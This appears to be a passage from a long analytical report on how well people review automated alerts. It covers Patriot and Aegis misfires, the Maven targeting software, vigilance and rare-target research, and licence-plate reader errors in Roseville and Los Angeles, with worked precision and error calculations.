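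The crew could check very little. Their battery sent the aircraft an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. It got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to their headquarters and no wider picture of the air traffic around them. A person had to approve the action, but almost all the crew's evidence came from the system whose output they were supposed to check.

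Failure to answer is also weaker evidence of a missile than it seems. A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles in the campaign at about 4,000 to one. Suppose 1% of friendly aircraft fail to answer and missiles never answer. Failure to answer then raises the odds that an object is a missile 100-fold, but the odds are still 40 to one that it is a friendly aircraft. The flight path would have to provide much more evidence to make firing the better choice, and the stored criteria were too broad to provide it.

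The British board also criticized the rules of engagement and the training, which had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous when the target is a real missile, and nobody in the battery could have known whether this one was.

In the F/A-18 case, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the first edition of Directive 3000.09, describes the events in *Army of None* (2018). Officers had been keeping the launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. When the false track appeared, an order went out to bring the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The people involved thought the decision to fire was still to come, but the battery was in automatic mode,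 so readying the launchers was enough to make the system fire.

The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot missile system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. It called for better identification of aircraft and more operator control over what a battery does, supported by changes to software, displays and training. Two of the batteries' eleven engagements shot down friendly aircraft, and the other nine were against enemy missiles.

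### How the Navy runs Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system, which links a warship's radars to its missiles, can also fire automatically. According to Scharre, its crews treat automation as a way to carry out the captain's intentions. The captain approves rules, called doctrine statements, that specify which tracks the system may engage and how much it may do alone. The rules can vary by threat, so they might require approval to fire at aircraft but allow an automatic response to fast, low-flying missiles. The crew use the fully automatic setting only when they expect an attack that would overwhelm them, and a fire inhibit switch can block every launch.

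A named person chooses the level of automation for the circumstances and can change it. This is an advantage over the Patriot practice of 2003, when crews mostly worked with criteria that other people had set long before, for a different war.

In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code. But crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain approved the shot. The investigators recommended displays that would make changes in altitude easier to see.

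In December 2024 another Aegis ship, the USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the aircraft for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. In both cases a person decided to fire, so careful control of the automatic modes could not have prevented either error.

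### Maven and targets chosen from a list

Missile defence crews are short of time because someone is attacking them. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, is a different case. It combines satellite pictures, drone video and other data, marks possible targets, and helps staff pass them to a unit that can strike. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to analyse drone video. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

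The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 article by Katrina Manson of Bloomberg on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers there correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures don't include a false positive rate, so readers can't calculate what share of Maven's proposed targets are wrong. They are also old by the standards of computer vision, and newer models may do much better. Buyers and lawmakers would need current figures for each type of object and weather.

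An official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that a person checks the result of every step that involves AI. Its staff had used AI to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. They had also tried a tool that recommended which weapons to use and in what order to attack, but found that it did worse than people.

How useful such checks are depends on how long they take. Emelia Probasco reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the corps wanted a targeting cell of about 20 people to be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If all 20 did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That may be plenty for an artillery piece in an open field, but it's not enough to find out who is inside a building in a town, so the reviewer would have to rely on someone else's earlier work.

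Maven also shows a gap in the American rules. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, and software that proposes targets to a person isn't usually considered a weapon. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the definition should include any software able to select targets and direct force without further human intervention. The case is strong because the choice of target is the step most likely to kill the wrong people, wherever the software runs. Even the wider definition would miss a system in which a person gives final approval but approves nearly every target.

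### The arguments over speed

Supporters of faster automation point to Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Most of these drones depend on a radio link that jamming or terrain can cut, and a drone that needs an operator's approval is useless without that link. People are also scarce, and *Defining Autonomy* estimates that a single small strike drone takes three to six people to operate. It argues that American forces should test autonomy in exercises now, because an army that waits will fall behind Russia, which learns from every engagement.

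The competitive argument rests on unsettled facts. CSIS says at one point that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on the drone itself, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security treats the Russian V2U drone as a real example, but relies on Ukrainian intelligence and on reports of the drone's capabilities. The ability to act without approval also doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Just Security notes that Anduril's Altius drones could run a whole mission alone, yet the company's chief executive described an operator making the final call on each target.

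Opponents point out that software errors repeat. A flawed classification rule leads to the same bad decision in every battery that uses it, perhaps within the same minute, while a tired officer makes only one. At that speed, there is no pause in which someone might notice the error. Blame is also harder to assign, because the commander approved a rule and the operator never saw the target.

Some suppliers want their own limits on how their products are used. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon held that suppliers must accept any lawful use, and in February and March 2026 it took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Anthropic's limits mattered more because the official standard was so vague, though a government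 can reasonably object to a private company deciding how it fights.

Much of the disagreement is about where the time pressure comes from. A ship's crew under missile attack can't delay, and requiring approval for each shot could get them killed. A targeting staff that wants 1,000 decisions an hour has set its own pace. It can slow down or hire more people, and so can a police force with too many license plate alerts. Sometimes a planned target is about to move and delay would be a military disadvantage, but that is a reason to speed up the check only for that target.

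Both sides need test results from realistic conditions, including skies with thousands of friendly aircraft and very few missiles. The Senate committee's draft would assign this testing to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

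## How well people review alerts

Article 14, the Pentagon's directive and London's facial recognition policy all depend on a person noticing when a machine is wrong. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly with simple laboratory tasks but also in studies of radiologists, airport screeners and army cadets.

### Sensitivity and bias

A reviewer who dismisses a real event may have been unable to tell it from a false one, or may have had a suspicion and decided it was too weak to report. Signal detection theory separates these two failures. Let H be the share of real events that a reviewer confirms and F the share of false alerts they confirm:

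sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer who confirms 84% of real events and 16% of false alerts has a sensitivity of about 2 and a bias of 0. A second reviewer, who confirms 69% of real events and 7% of false alerts, also has a sensitivity of about 2, but a bias of about 0.5. The second reviewer is about as good at telling real events from false alerts but wants more evidence before confirming an alert, so misses almost twice as many real events. Better pictures or more training might help a reviewer with low sensitivity, but the second reviewer needs a reason to confirm alerts on less evidence.

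### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airmen hunted German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed submarines' blips more often the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had people watch a pointer move in steps around a clock-like dial and report the occasional double step. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Later studies found that at least half of the eventual loss comes in the first 15 minutes.

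Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes two teams that reached opposite conclusions in 1963. One found that observers became more reluctant to report a signal, and the other found that they became less able to tell signals from noise. A third possibility is that observers sometimes look away or daydream, which lowers both hits and false alarms and is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations.

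The cause of the decline affects what a supervisor should do. New instructions might help a reluctant observer, but an inattentive one needs a break. Mackworth found that urging people to pay attention had no effect. A half-hour break, or even a telephone call, reduced or removed the decline. In a 1958 experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced it.

Automated alerts spare people from watching an empty screen, but a reviewer with a long queue of mostly false alerts is in a similar position to Mackworth's observers. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect fewer signals when uneventful items arrive faster or at irregular times, both of which are common in alert queues.

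### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search artificial X-ray images of baggage for banned objects. People missed 7% of the objects when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the bags did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of how people detect rare and common targets, drawn from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer "nothing there", by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished.

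The shift makes sense for someone trying to minimize total errors. Suppose a screener with a sensitivity of 3 checks 10,000 bags, of which 100 contain a weapon. With a bias that misses 7% of the weapons, the screener also searches about 630 harmless bags, compared with about 65 with a bias that misses 30%. The second bias produces far fewer errors in total but lets through 23 more weapons. Most airports would gladly search the roughly 25 extra bags needed to find each of those weapons.

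Even experienced reviewers miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe found that expert readers of mammograms missed 30% of cancers in their normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common (*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*). Because the cancers were the same, harder images can't explain the difference.

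Most laboratory studies use targets that appear in 2% to 5% of images, and few go below 1%. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening to study much rarer targets, and found that detection was "disturbingly poor".

The share of a reviewer's alerts that are real events is the system's precision, not the base rate in the street or desert. Agents using the invented border system, with its 8% precision, see a real event about once in every 12 alerts, which is rare enough to make them reluctant to confirm one. In London, more than 99% of facial recognition alerts are correct, so false matches are rare. If the same effect applies, officers there will be too ready to accept a match. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment on matching unfamiliar faces in which people missed more mismatches when these were rare, but only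 if the experimenters told them after each answer whether it was right. Officers do get such feedback, because most of the people they stop turn out to be the person on the list.

### After many false alarms

People who receive many false alarms respond more slowly to the next one, or stop responding. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites earlier hospital studies that found between 85% and 99.4% of alarms were invalid. A nurse in intensive care may face up to 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes. Clinical studies from 2014 and 2015 found that this slows the response to real emergencies.

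Security operations centres, where analysts check alerts about possible attacks on computer networks, have the same trouble. Conklin and colleagues repeat the widely quoted figures that the average centre receives 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67% of them, and says 83% are false positives. These figures come from a 2023 report by Vectra AI, which sells software for detecting attacks and so benefits if customers think their present alerts are poor. They were also reported by security teams rather than measured.

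Independent measurements of how well people review alerts are scarce. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 core studies of AI tools that filter or rank security alerts, and graded evidence from vendors separately from peer-reviewed trials with working analysts. Only a few of the studies ran tests in a real security operations centre. One study that measured real alerts, at a single large site, linked only about 0.01% of them to actual attacks.

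If 83% of 4,484 daily alerts are false, about 760 a day are true. If only 0.01% came from real attacks, the same centre would see one about every two days. The figures come from different places, but much of the gap is probably due to different definitions of a true alert. An alert about an unusual login can be accurate even if the person logging in is an employee on holiday. Anyone who quotes a false positive rate for a security centre should therefore say whether "true" means that the event happened or that it was an attack.

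Ndichu and colleagues write that overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alert, skim for those the software rates as severe, or rely too much on its ratings, and that attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. In an example from Conklin and colleagues, a submarine's cybersecurity display might show a sailor a hostile connection next to a notice about outdated printer software. Some alerts result from how the system was installed and never go away. It is reasonable for a sailor to learn to ignore these, but a sailor who does so may also stop looking at the display.

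### Trusting an alert and trusting silence

The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alerting system. Compliance means acting when the system sends an alert, and reliance means holding back when it sends none. A guard who runs to every alarm is highly compliant, while one who never checks the cameras unless an alarm sounds is highly reliant.

False positives mainly damage compliance, because people learn that an alert often means nothing. False negatives should damage reliance, because people who know a system misses things have a reason to look for themselves. False positives can damage both if they are bad enough that people decide the whole system is useless.

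Operators hear about false positives far more often than false negatives. A border agent may see dozens of false alerts in a shift and never hear about the people a surveillance tower missed. Over time, the agent is likely to trust alerts too little and to assume too readily that an area is clear when there is no alert.

Automation bias also has two forms, which match Meyer's distinction. People commit an error of commission when they follow a wrong alert or recommendation, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. Experiments on AI advice mostly measure errors of commission, since researchers can easily show someone a wrong answer and count how often people accept it. A deployer therefore can't use these results to estimate how often its guards will miss an intruder when the system raises no alert.

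### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

The largest experiment on a task close to military alert review had about 9,000 participants, roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked them to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft.

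In most rounds, participants then received advice. The experimenters told them that it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could keep or change their answer, and they changed it 23% of the time.

People with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. The estimated rate was 20% for those with the least knowledge, experience and familiarity, peaked at 25% among those in between, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The advice was sometimes right, though, so these rates measure how willing people were to defer, whether or not deferring was a mistake.

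The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer to the advice. Trained operators know their subject better, but they also work with systems that are usually right, whereas the advice in Horowitz and Kahn's study was no more accurate than chance. That difference matters because earlier research found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies.

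Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the first experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. When the aircraft was clear enough to identify but the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets changed their answer to match the advice in an estimated 8% of cases and the civilians in 18%. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the AI was described as extensively tested, but this description made almost no difference to the civilians.

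Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the result, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%. The result held after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians had also taken part three years before the cadets, when most people hadn't yet used a chatbot.

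Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. This figure probably exaggerates people's distrust. The calculation uses about as many rounds as it would if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the person's first answer already agreed with the AI. It would then count people as rejecting the advice when they had nothing to change.

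People seem to resist bad automated advice better in their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies without it all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the few studies that found bias in such experts found much less of it. This is encouraging for hospitals and police forces, although experts in a study know they are being watched and don't have a long queue of alerts to clear.

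### Checking a face match

People are bad at comparing photographs of strangers, and face recognition software makes the comparison harder because it picks out strangers who look alike. David White and colleagues tested this in 2015 with software that screened passport applications for fraud. Student volunteers who were given a photograph and a list of the software's closest matches made errors on more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better, but specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, were more accurate than both groups by about 20 percentage points.

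A London officer's job is easier in some ways, because the software proposes one match instead of a list, and the officer can see the person face to face, ask questions and check documents. But the officer has less time, and the software proposed the match because it had scored the two faces as similar. The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson did doubt the match, so the failure was in what they did next.

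Practice alone didn't help the passport officers, which suggests that a force can't assume its reviewers will improve with experience. It should test them on pairs of similar faces before relying on them, and use the results to select or train reviewers. The test should include both correct and false matches, since an officer who accepts everything would score perfectly on a test with only correct ones.

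### How a reviewer can make results worse

A reviewer who sees only alerts can remove false positives but can't recover anything the system missed. Review therefore can't raise recall, and it lowers recall when the reviewer dismisses a true alert. Whether review reduces the total number of errors depends on how many of the alerts were false.

An unbiased reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5 confirms 77% of real events and 23% of false alerts. The table shows what happens to 1,000 alerts from a precise system and from an imprecise one. The third row in each group is for a reviewer with the same sensitivity and the bias that produces the fewest errors.

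| System and reviewer | Real events dismissed | False alerts confirmed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 real, 100 false: no review | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Unbiased reviewer | 204 | 23 | 227 |
| Fewest-errors reviewer | 12 | 76 | 88 |
| 80 real, 920 false: no review | 0 | 920 | 920 |
| Unbiased reviewer | 18 | 209 | 227 |
| Fewest-errors reviewer | 65 | 8 | 73 |

The unbiased reviewer is wrong 23% of the time with either system, so their review adds errors whenever fewer than 23% of the alerts are false. With the precise system, the reviewer who makes the fewest errors approves 96% of alerts, which would look like rubber-stamping to a supervisor. With the imprecise system, that reviewer dismisses 65 of the 80 real events, much as people miss weapons in searches where weapons are rare.

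Review should often aim to minimise total harm rather than the number of errors. Suppose that confirming a false alert does ten times as much harm as dismissing a real one, because it leads to an armed stop. If dismissing a real alert counts as 1 unit of harm, the precise system's 100 false alerts do 1,000 units of harm without review. The unbiased reviewer reduces this to about 430, despite making more than twice as many errors. A deployer has to tell reviewers which error is worse, just as it has to weigh the consequences of errors when choosing a review band. Otherwise reviewers will develop their own bias, probably one that reflects how often alerts have been right.

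These figures also assume that the reviewer finds the system's false alerts no harder to judge than any others. Suppose that 60 of the 100 false alerts from the precise system are lookalikes, which the reviewer confirms as often as real events. The unbiased reviewer then catches about 45 of the 100 false alerts instead of 77. Repeated review doesn't correct errors that the reviewer and the system share. The Patriot crew in 2003 had an extreme form of this problem.

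### Planted test items

Airport X-ray machines in many countries occasionally insert a fake image of a gun or bomb into a picture of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. Authorities use these images mainly to train screeners and to find those who need more training. The images may also directly improve detection by making threats seem more common.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested probe trials, which are test displays mixed in with the ordinary ones, on students searching for letters. In one experiment, 102 people looked for a T among L-shapes, and a tenth of the ordinary displays contained one. Adding 50 test displays to 250 ordinary ones raised the share of real targets people found, while false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with 32 people and two possible targets,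 detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that people were less likely to miss a target by never looking at it.

People improved only at finding the kinds of target that the researchers had planted. When they searched for both Ts and Os but the researchers planted only Ts, they became no better at finding Os. If a school planted only pistols in its camera alerts, its guards might not get better at spotting rifles.

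Planting test items also takes up reviewers' time. Becker and colleagues used one test item for every five real ones in the experiment with a single target, and one for every three in the experiments with two targets. At those rates, a shift of 1,000 real alerts would need between 200 and about 330 test items. They didn't test lower rates or targets rarer than one in ten. A deployer could still justify planting a few test items to measure each reviewer's sensitivity and bias, provided that some are real events and others are convincing false alerts.

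Earlier attempts to reduce misses of rare targets had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only one, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection. It also increased false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that when airport screeners checked a set of bags with many threats, the benefit lasted into the next set, where threats were again rare. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

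### Feedback, second reviewers and more time

Feedback reduced the decline in detection among Mackworth's observers, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer made people even more reluctant to report rare targets. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Planted items partly avoid this, because the reviewer gets feedback mainly on targets. False feedback that exaggerates people's misses also reduces the problem in experiments, but an employer that regularly lied to its reviewers would soon lose their trust.

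The evidence on whether a second reviewer helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which having two people search reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it didn't. In the second, the two people worked together on the same search, so their errors were probably not independent. A deployer that uses two reviewers should hide each one's answer from the other until both have decided.

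More time helps with only some mistakes. Wolfe and colleagues made people wait before they could answer, and they still missed rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that in many misses, people had seen the target but pressed "absent" too quickly. Letting them correct their last answer removed many of those errors. An "undo" button is easy to add to any alert screen, but it can't help someone who never looked at the right part of the picture. Using an eye tracker to show searchers which parts they hadn't yet looked at didn't help either.

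### Remedies that still need testing

Many designers recommend that reviewers judge each case before seeing the machine's answer or score. This is a sensible way to keep the reviewer's errors independent of the machine's. But everyone in both aircraft experiments judged first, so the results can't show whether doing so reduces automation bias. A proper test would show half the reviewers the machine's answer at the start. The advice is also hard to follow for many alerts, because a reviewer who receives an alert already knows what the machine concluded.

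Conklin and colleagues cite a long-running study of analysts in a working security centre who used a language model to make sense of alerts and find context, but not to make the final decision. Based on observing their work, the study recommends showing analysts evidence instead of a verdict. In video surveillance, this would mean showing reviewers the original video instead of a label and a score. Adding an explanation isn't the same as showing the evidence, and Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely.

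Nobody has established a safe number of alerts per shift for camera or face-match reviewers. The chemical industry's alarm targets are for a different job. The vigilance experiments support regular breaks but don't show how many alerts a person can judge between breaks. A deployer could find out by planting test items early and late in a shift and comparing the results.

Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the limit to the reviewer's other work. On a submarine, software would estimate how busy the crew are from the ship's depth, the number of nearby vessels and similar data, and hold back minor alerts when they are very busy. They have not yet tested this design, and it could make the crew too trusting of whatever the software lets through. They therefore want the software to save every alert it handles on its own so that it can be audited later, and to send some of these alerts to a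 person at regular intervals.

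## Checking an alert before anyone acts on it

A reviewer who looks at a picture can check only part of an alert. A plate reader's alert for a stolen car is correct only if the camera read the plate correctly, the list of wanted cars was right about that plate, and nobody has since withdrawn the report. Police in Roseville, California, check all of this before a stop and say that no misread plate has led to one. Police in Los Angeles confirmed that plates matched the list, then learned that the cars weren't stolen. Armed officers responded to a gun alert at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, even though staff had correctly dismissed it within two minutes.

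### Roseville's six steps

The Roseville Police Department reviewed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 in which plate readers had flagged a car as stolen or linked to a felony. The software had misread the plate in 1,011 of them and read it correctly in the other 416 (29%), according to Carscoops, which summarises police records that Business Insider obtained. In one case the software kept reading a 9 as an 8, so it repeatedly flagged the same innocent driver.

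The department requires these steps, in order:

1. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the plate on the list.
2. The dispatcher asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the car.
3. If the plate seems to match, officers search the area where the camera saw it.
4. An officer reads the plate on the car itself.
5. The officer reads the number out to the dispatcher.
6. Officers may stop the car only once the department has confirmed that there is still an active criminal violation linked to it.

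The first step should catch most misreads, because a person can usually tell a 9 from an 8. Steps 4 and 5 repeat the comparison with better evidence, which helps when the photograph is too blurred for the dispatcher to judge. The call in step 2 checks for errors in the list rather than in the camera's reading.

The department reports that none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest, but it does not say at which step they ended. Dispatchers may have caught nearly all of them, or officers may often have looked for the car and failed to find it. In either case, few misreads would have reached the later checks. A count of how many alerts ended at each step would show how often each happened. Even if every misread had been a fair test of the procedure, no stops in 1,011 would be compatible with a true rate of about three in 1,000, and the repeated reports of one driver mean that there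 were fewer than 1,011 separate tests.

In Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026, a camera misread an SUV's plate and officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The officers realised their mistake several minutes later. Checking the SUV's actual plate against the list before the stop would probably have prevented the mistake.

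Roseville can follow six steps partly because it receives few alerts. If the 1,427 were all it received in the two years, it averaged about two a day, whereas Oakland's cameras produced 126 an hour.

### Why Flock and Roseville disagree

Flock Safety, which supplies cameras to both Roseville and Oakland, doesn't deny that Roseville had problems but calls the city's installation unusual. Roseville asked for cameras that photograph only the backs of cars, mounted them higher and farther from traffic than Flock recommends, and used older hardware. Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* reports that the city chose rear views to avoid recording faces. On this account, Roseville gave up some accuracy for privacy, and its dispatchers had to catch the additional errors.

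Flock also told reporters that the cameras' performance there has significantly improved, which the police dispute. Techdirt objects that the company has offered no evidence. Emails in the police records show supervisors complaining of "blatant misreads" and a Flock product manager replying that he was "writing code as we speak", so the company was at least working on the problem. A second count of alerts, using the same method as the first, would show whether the work succeeded.

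Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* reports that Flock has at various times put its accuracy at between 93% and 99%. That range and the 29% figure can both be true, because Flock's range appears to describe all plates that pass a camera, while the 29% describes only those that trigger an alert.

Suppose a camera reads a million plates, 100 of them on a wanted list, and gets 95% right. It correctly reports 95 wanted cars but also misreads about 50,000 plates. If one misread in 200 matches a number on the list, that makes 250 false alerts. Precision is then 95 ÷ 345, or about 28%. A longer list makes this worse, because a misread is more likely to match a plate on it. A police force therefore can't tell from a vendor's accuracy figure how many of its own alerts will be right.

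### Los Angeles and the cars that were no longer stolen

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025. (ALPR stands for automated license plate reader.) The department's cameras made 210,568,103 reads in those two months. The review then follows what officers did about alerts from one group of cameras, those inside police cars:

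| Outcome recorded for in-car alerts | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts | 50,183 |
| Different plates | 5,911 |
| Match confirmed, but "no action taken" | 4,575 |
| Match confirmed, but the recorded action was inaccurate | 1,182 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Match confirmed, but the vehicle was not stolen | 161 |
| Stops that led to arrests | 68, with 74 people arrested |

There was thus about one confirmed match to a car that wasn't stolen for every two stolen cars recovered. In those 161 cases, the camera read the plate correctly and the officer checked it correctly, but the list was wrong, often because nobody had removed a car after its recovery.

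Officers can't catch this by looking more carefully. Let r be the share of alerts in which the plate really matches the list, and s the share of those matches for which the list is still right. Then

precision = r × s

With Roseville's r of 29% and a hypothetical s of 90%, precision is 26%. A perfect image check would remove every misread and raise r to 100%, but precision would rise only to 90%, because the image doesn't show whether the owner has recovered the car. The check may make the remaining errors more dangerous, since an officer who has just seen the plate match has more reason to expect the driver to be a thief.

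Out-of-date entries can also cause a disproportionate share of alerts. The owner of a recovered car may drive it past the same cameras every day, while a thief may hide a stolen car or change its plates. If 2% of the entries on a list are out of date and those cars pass cameras ten times as often as the others, they account for about 17% of correctly read matches.

Los Angeles uses three lists with different rules for removing a plate. Entries in the California Department of Justice's database stay until the agency that made them removes them, and the county sheriff's entries don't expire automatically either. The city police's own manual entries expire after three days, compared with 30 days for Roseville's. A short expiry limits how long a recovered car can trigger alerts, but it also drops a car that is still missing unless somebody enters it again. Asking the listing agency at the time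 of the alert whether an entry is still current avoids that trade-off.

Roseville requires that call. Under Los Angeles policy, officers "shall attempt to verify records" before an investigative stop, so they can still go ahead if the attempt fails. The alert does not immediately show why the plate is on the list, so officers have to look that up on the car's computer. What they find affects how they approach the driver. In 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests, they used high-risk tactics, which typically involve drawing their weapons, calling for backup and a helicopter, and ordering people out of the car.

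The police replied that such errors generally come from "the timing of record updates outside of the Department's control", according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. Another police force may be slow to clear a plate, or an owner may not report that the car has turned up. The department does control some updates, because its own unit adds and removes Los Angeles entries around the clock. But it can't control whether owners report a recovered car. If an owner doesn't, even calling the agency that listed the car won't reveal the error, because the agency will confirm that the car is still wanted. Officers who have made every check should therefore still allow for the possibility that the driver is the owner.

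### Entries that were wrong from the start

A list can also be wrong from the day it is written. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes the account of Joel Feder, an editor at the motoring website The Drive, who was reviewing a Range Rover with the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM. A California police force had recorded a stolen plate, 34 03 DTM, as 34 DTM, leaving out the small digits in the middle. The cameras also missed the small digits on Feder's plate, so they matched his car to the stolen one. Police in Minnesota tracked him for days and then stopped him.

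A dispatcher comparing the photograph with the entry might well have approved the alert, since all five large characters matched. Calling California would have helped only if the caller had read out the whole plate, because the answer to "do you still want 34 DTM?" was yes. The caller needs to compare the full plate, state and vehicle description with the original crime report, not just ask whether the entry is still active.

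### Whose cameras flagged the 161 cars

The inspector general's review found that officers confirmed 161 matches for vehicles that later investigation showed were not stolen. It does not give the number of drivers officers stopped, so it does not support 404 Media's report that police "pulled over" 161 innocent people. It also does not support the outlet's link between the stops and the department's decision to let its Flock contract lapse. Sometimes an officer could have learned from the in-car computer that the record was out of date.

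The alerts did not come from Flock's cameras. The department uses three suppliers:

| Supplier | Cameras | Outcomes in the review? |
|---|---|---|
| Axon | about 1,500 inside police cars | Yes |
| Motorola | 140 on car roofs, 160 on poles, seven on trailers | No |
| Flock | 138 on poles | No |

Axon's application lets officers record what they did about an alert. It is easy to confuse with Flock's software, which investigators use to search the stored Axon plate reads. The lists caused these errors, and Axon and Motorola cameras also compare plates with lists, so dropping Flock would probably not have prevented any of the 161 cases.

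The 210.6 million reads come from all the cameras, but the 50,183 alerts cover only part of the system, so dividing one by the other does not give a valid alert rate.

### What the Los Angeles records leave out

The 161 cases are not a reliable count of wrongful alerts. If an officer selects nothing, Axon's application records "no action taken", so the 4,575 entries under that heading mix deliberate decisions with missing answers. An officer can choose only one outcome, even if a stop produced both an arrest and a recovered car. When several police cars reach the same scene, each gets an alert and can record a different result. The four largest outcome groups add up to 6,255, more than the 5,911 plates they are meant to describe, so some incidents must appear more than once.

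The inspector general's staff watched body-camera video for the stops that ended in arrests, which makes the figures for those stops the most dependable. But a mistaken stop usually ends without an arrest, so the cases that matter most for false positives had the weakest check.

The review also doesn't give the number of misread plates, although officers can mark an alert as incorrect. Roseville's 416 "correct matches" are plates that the camera read correctly, but the department doesn't say how many owners had already recovered their cars. Each city has counted only one of these two errors, so neither can say what share of its alerts were correct.

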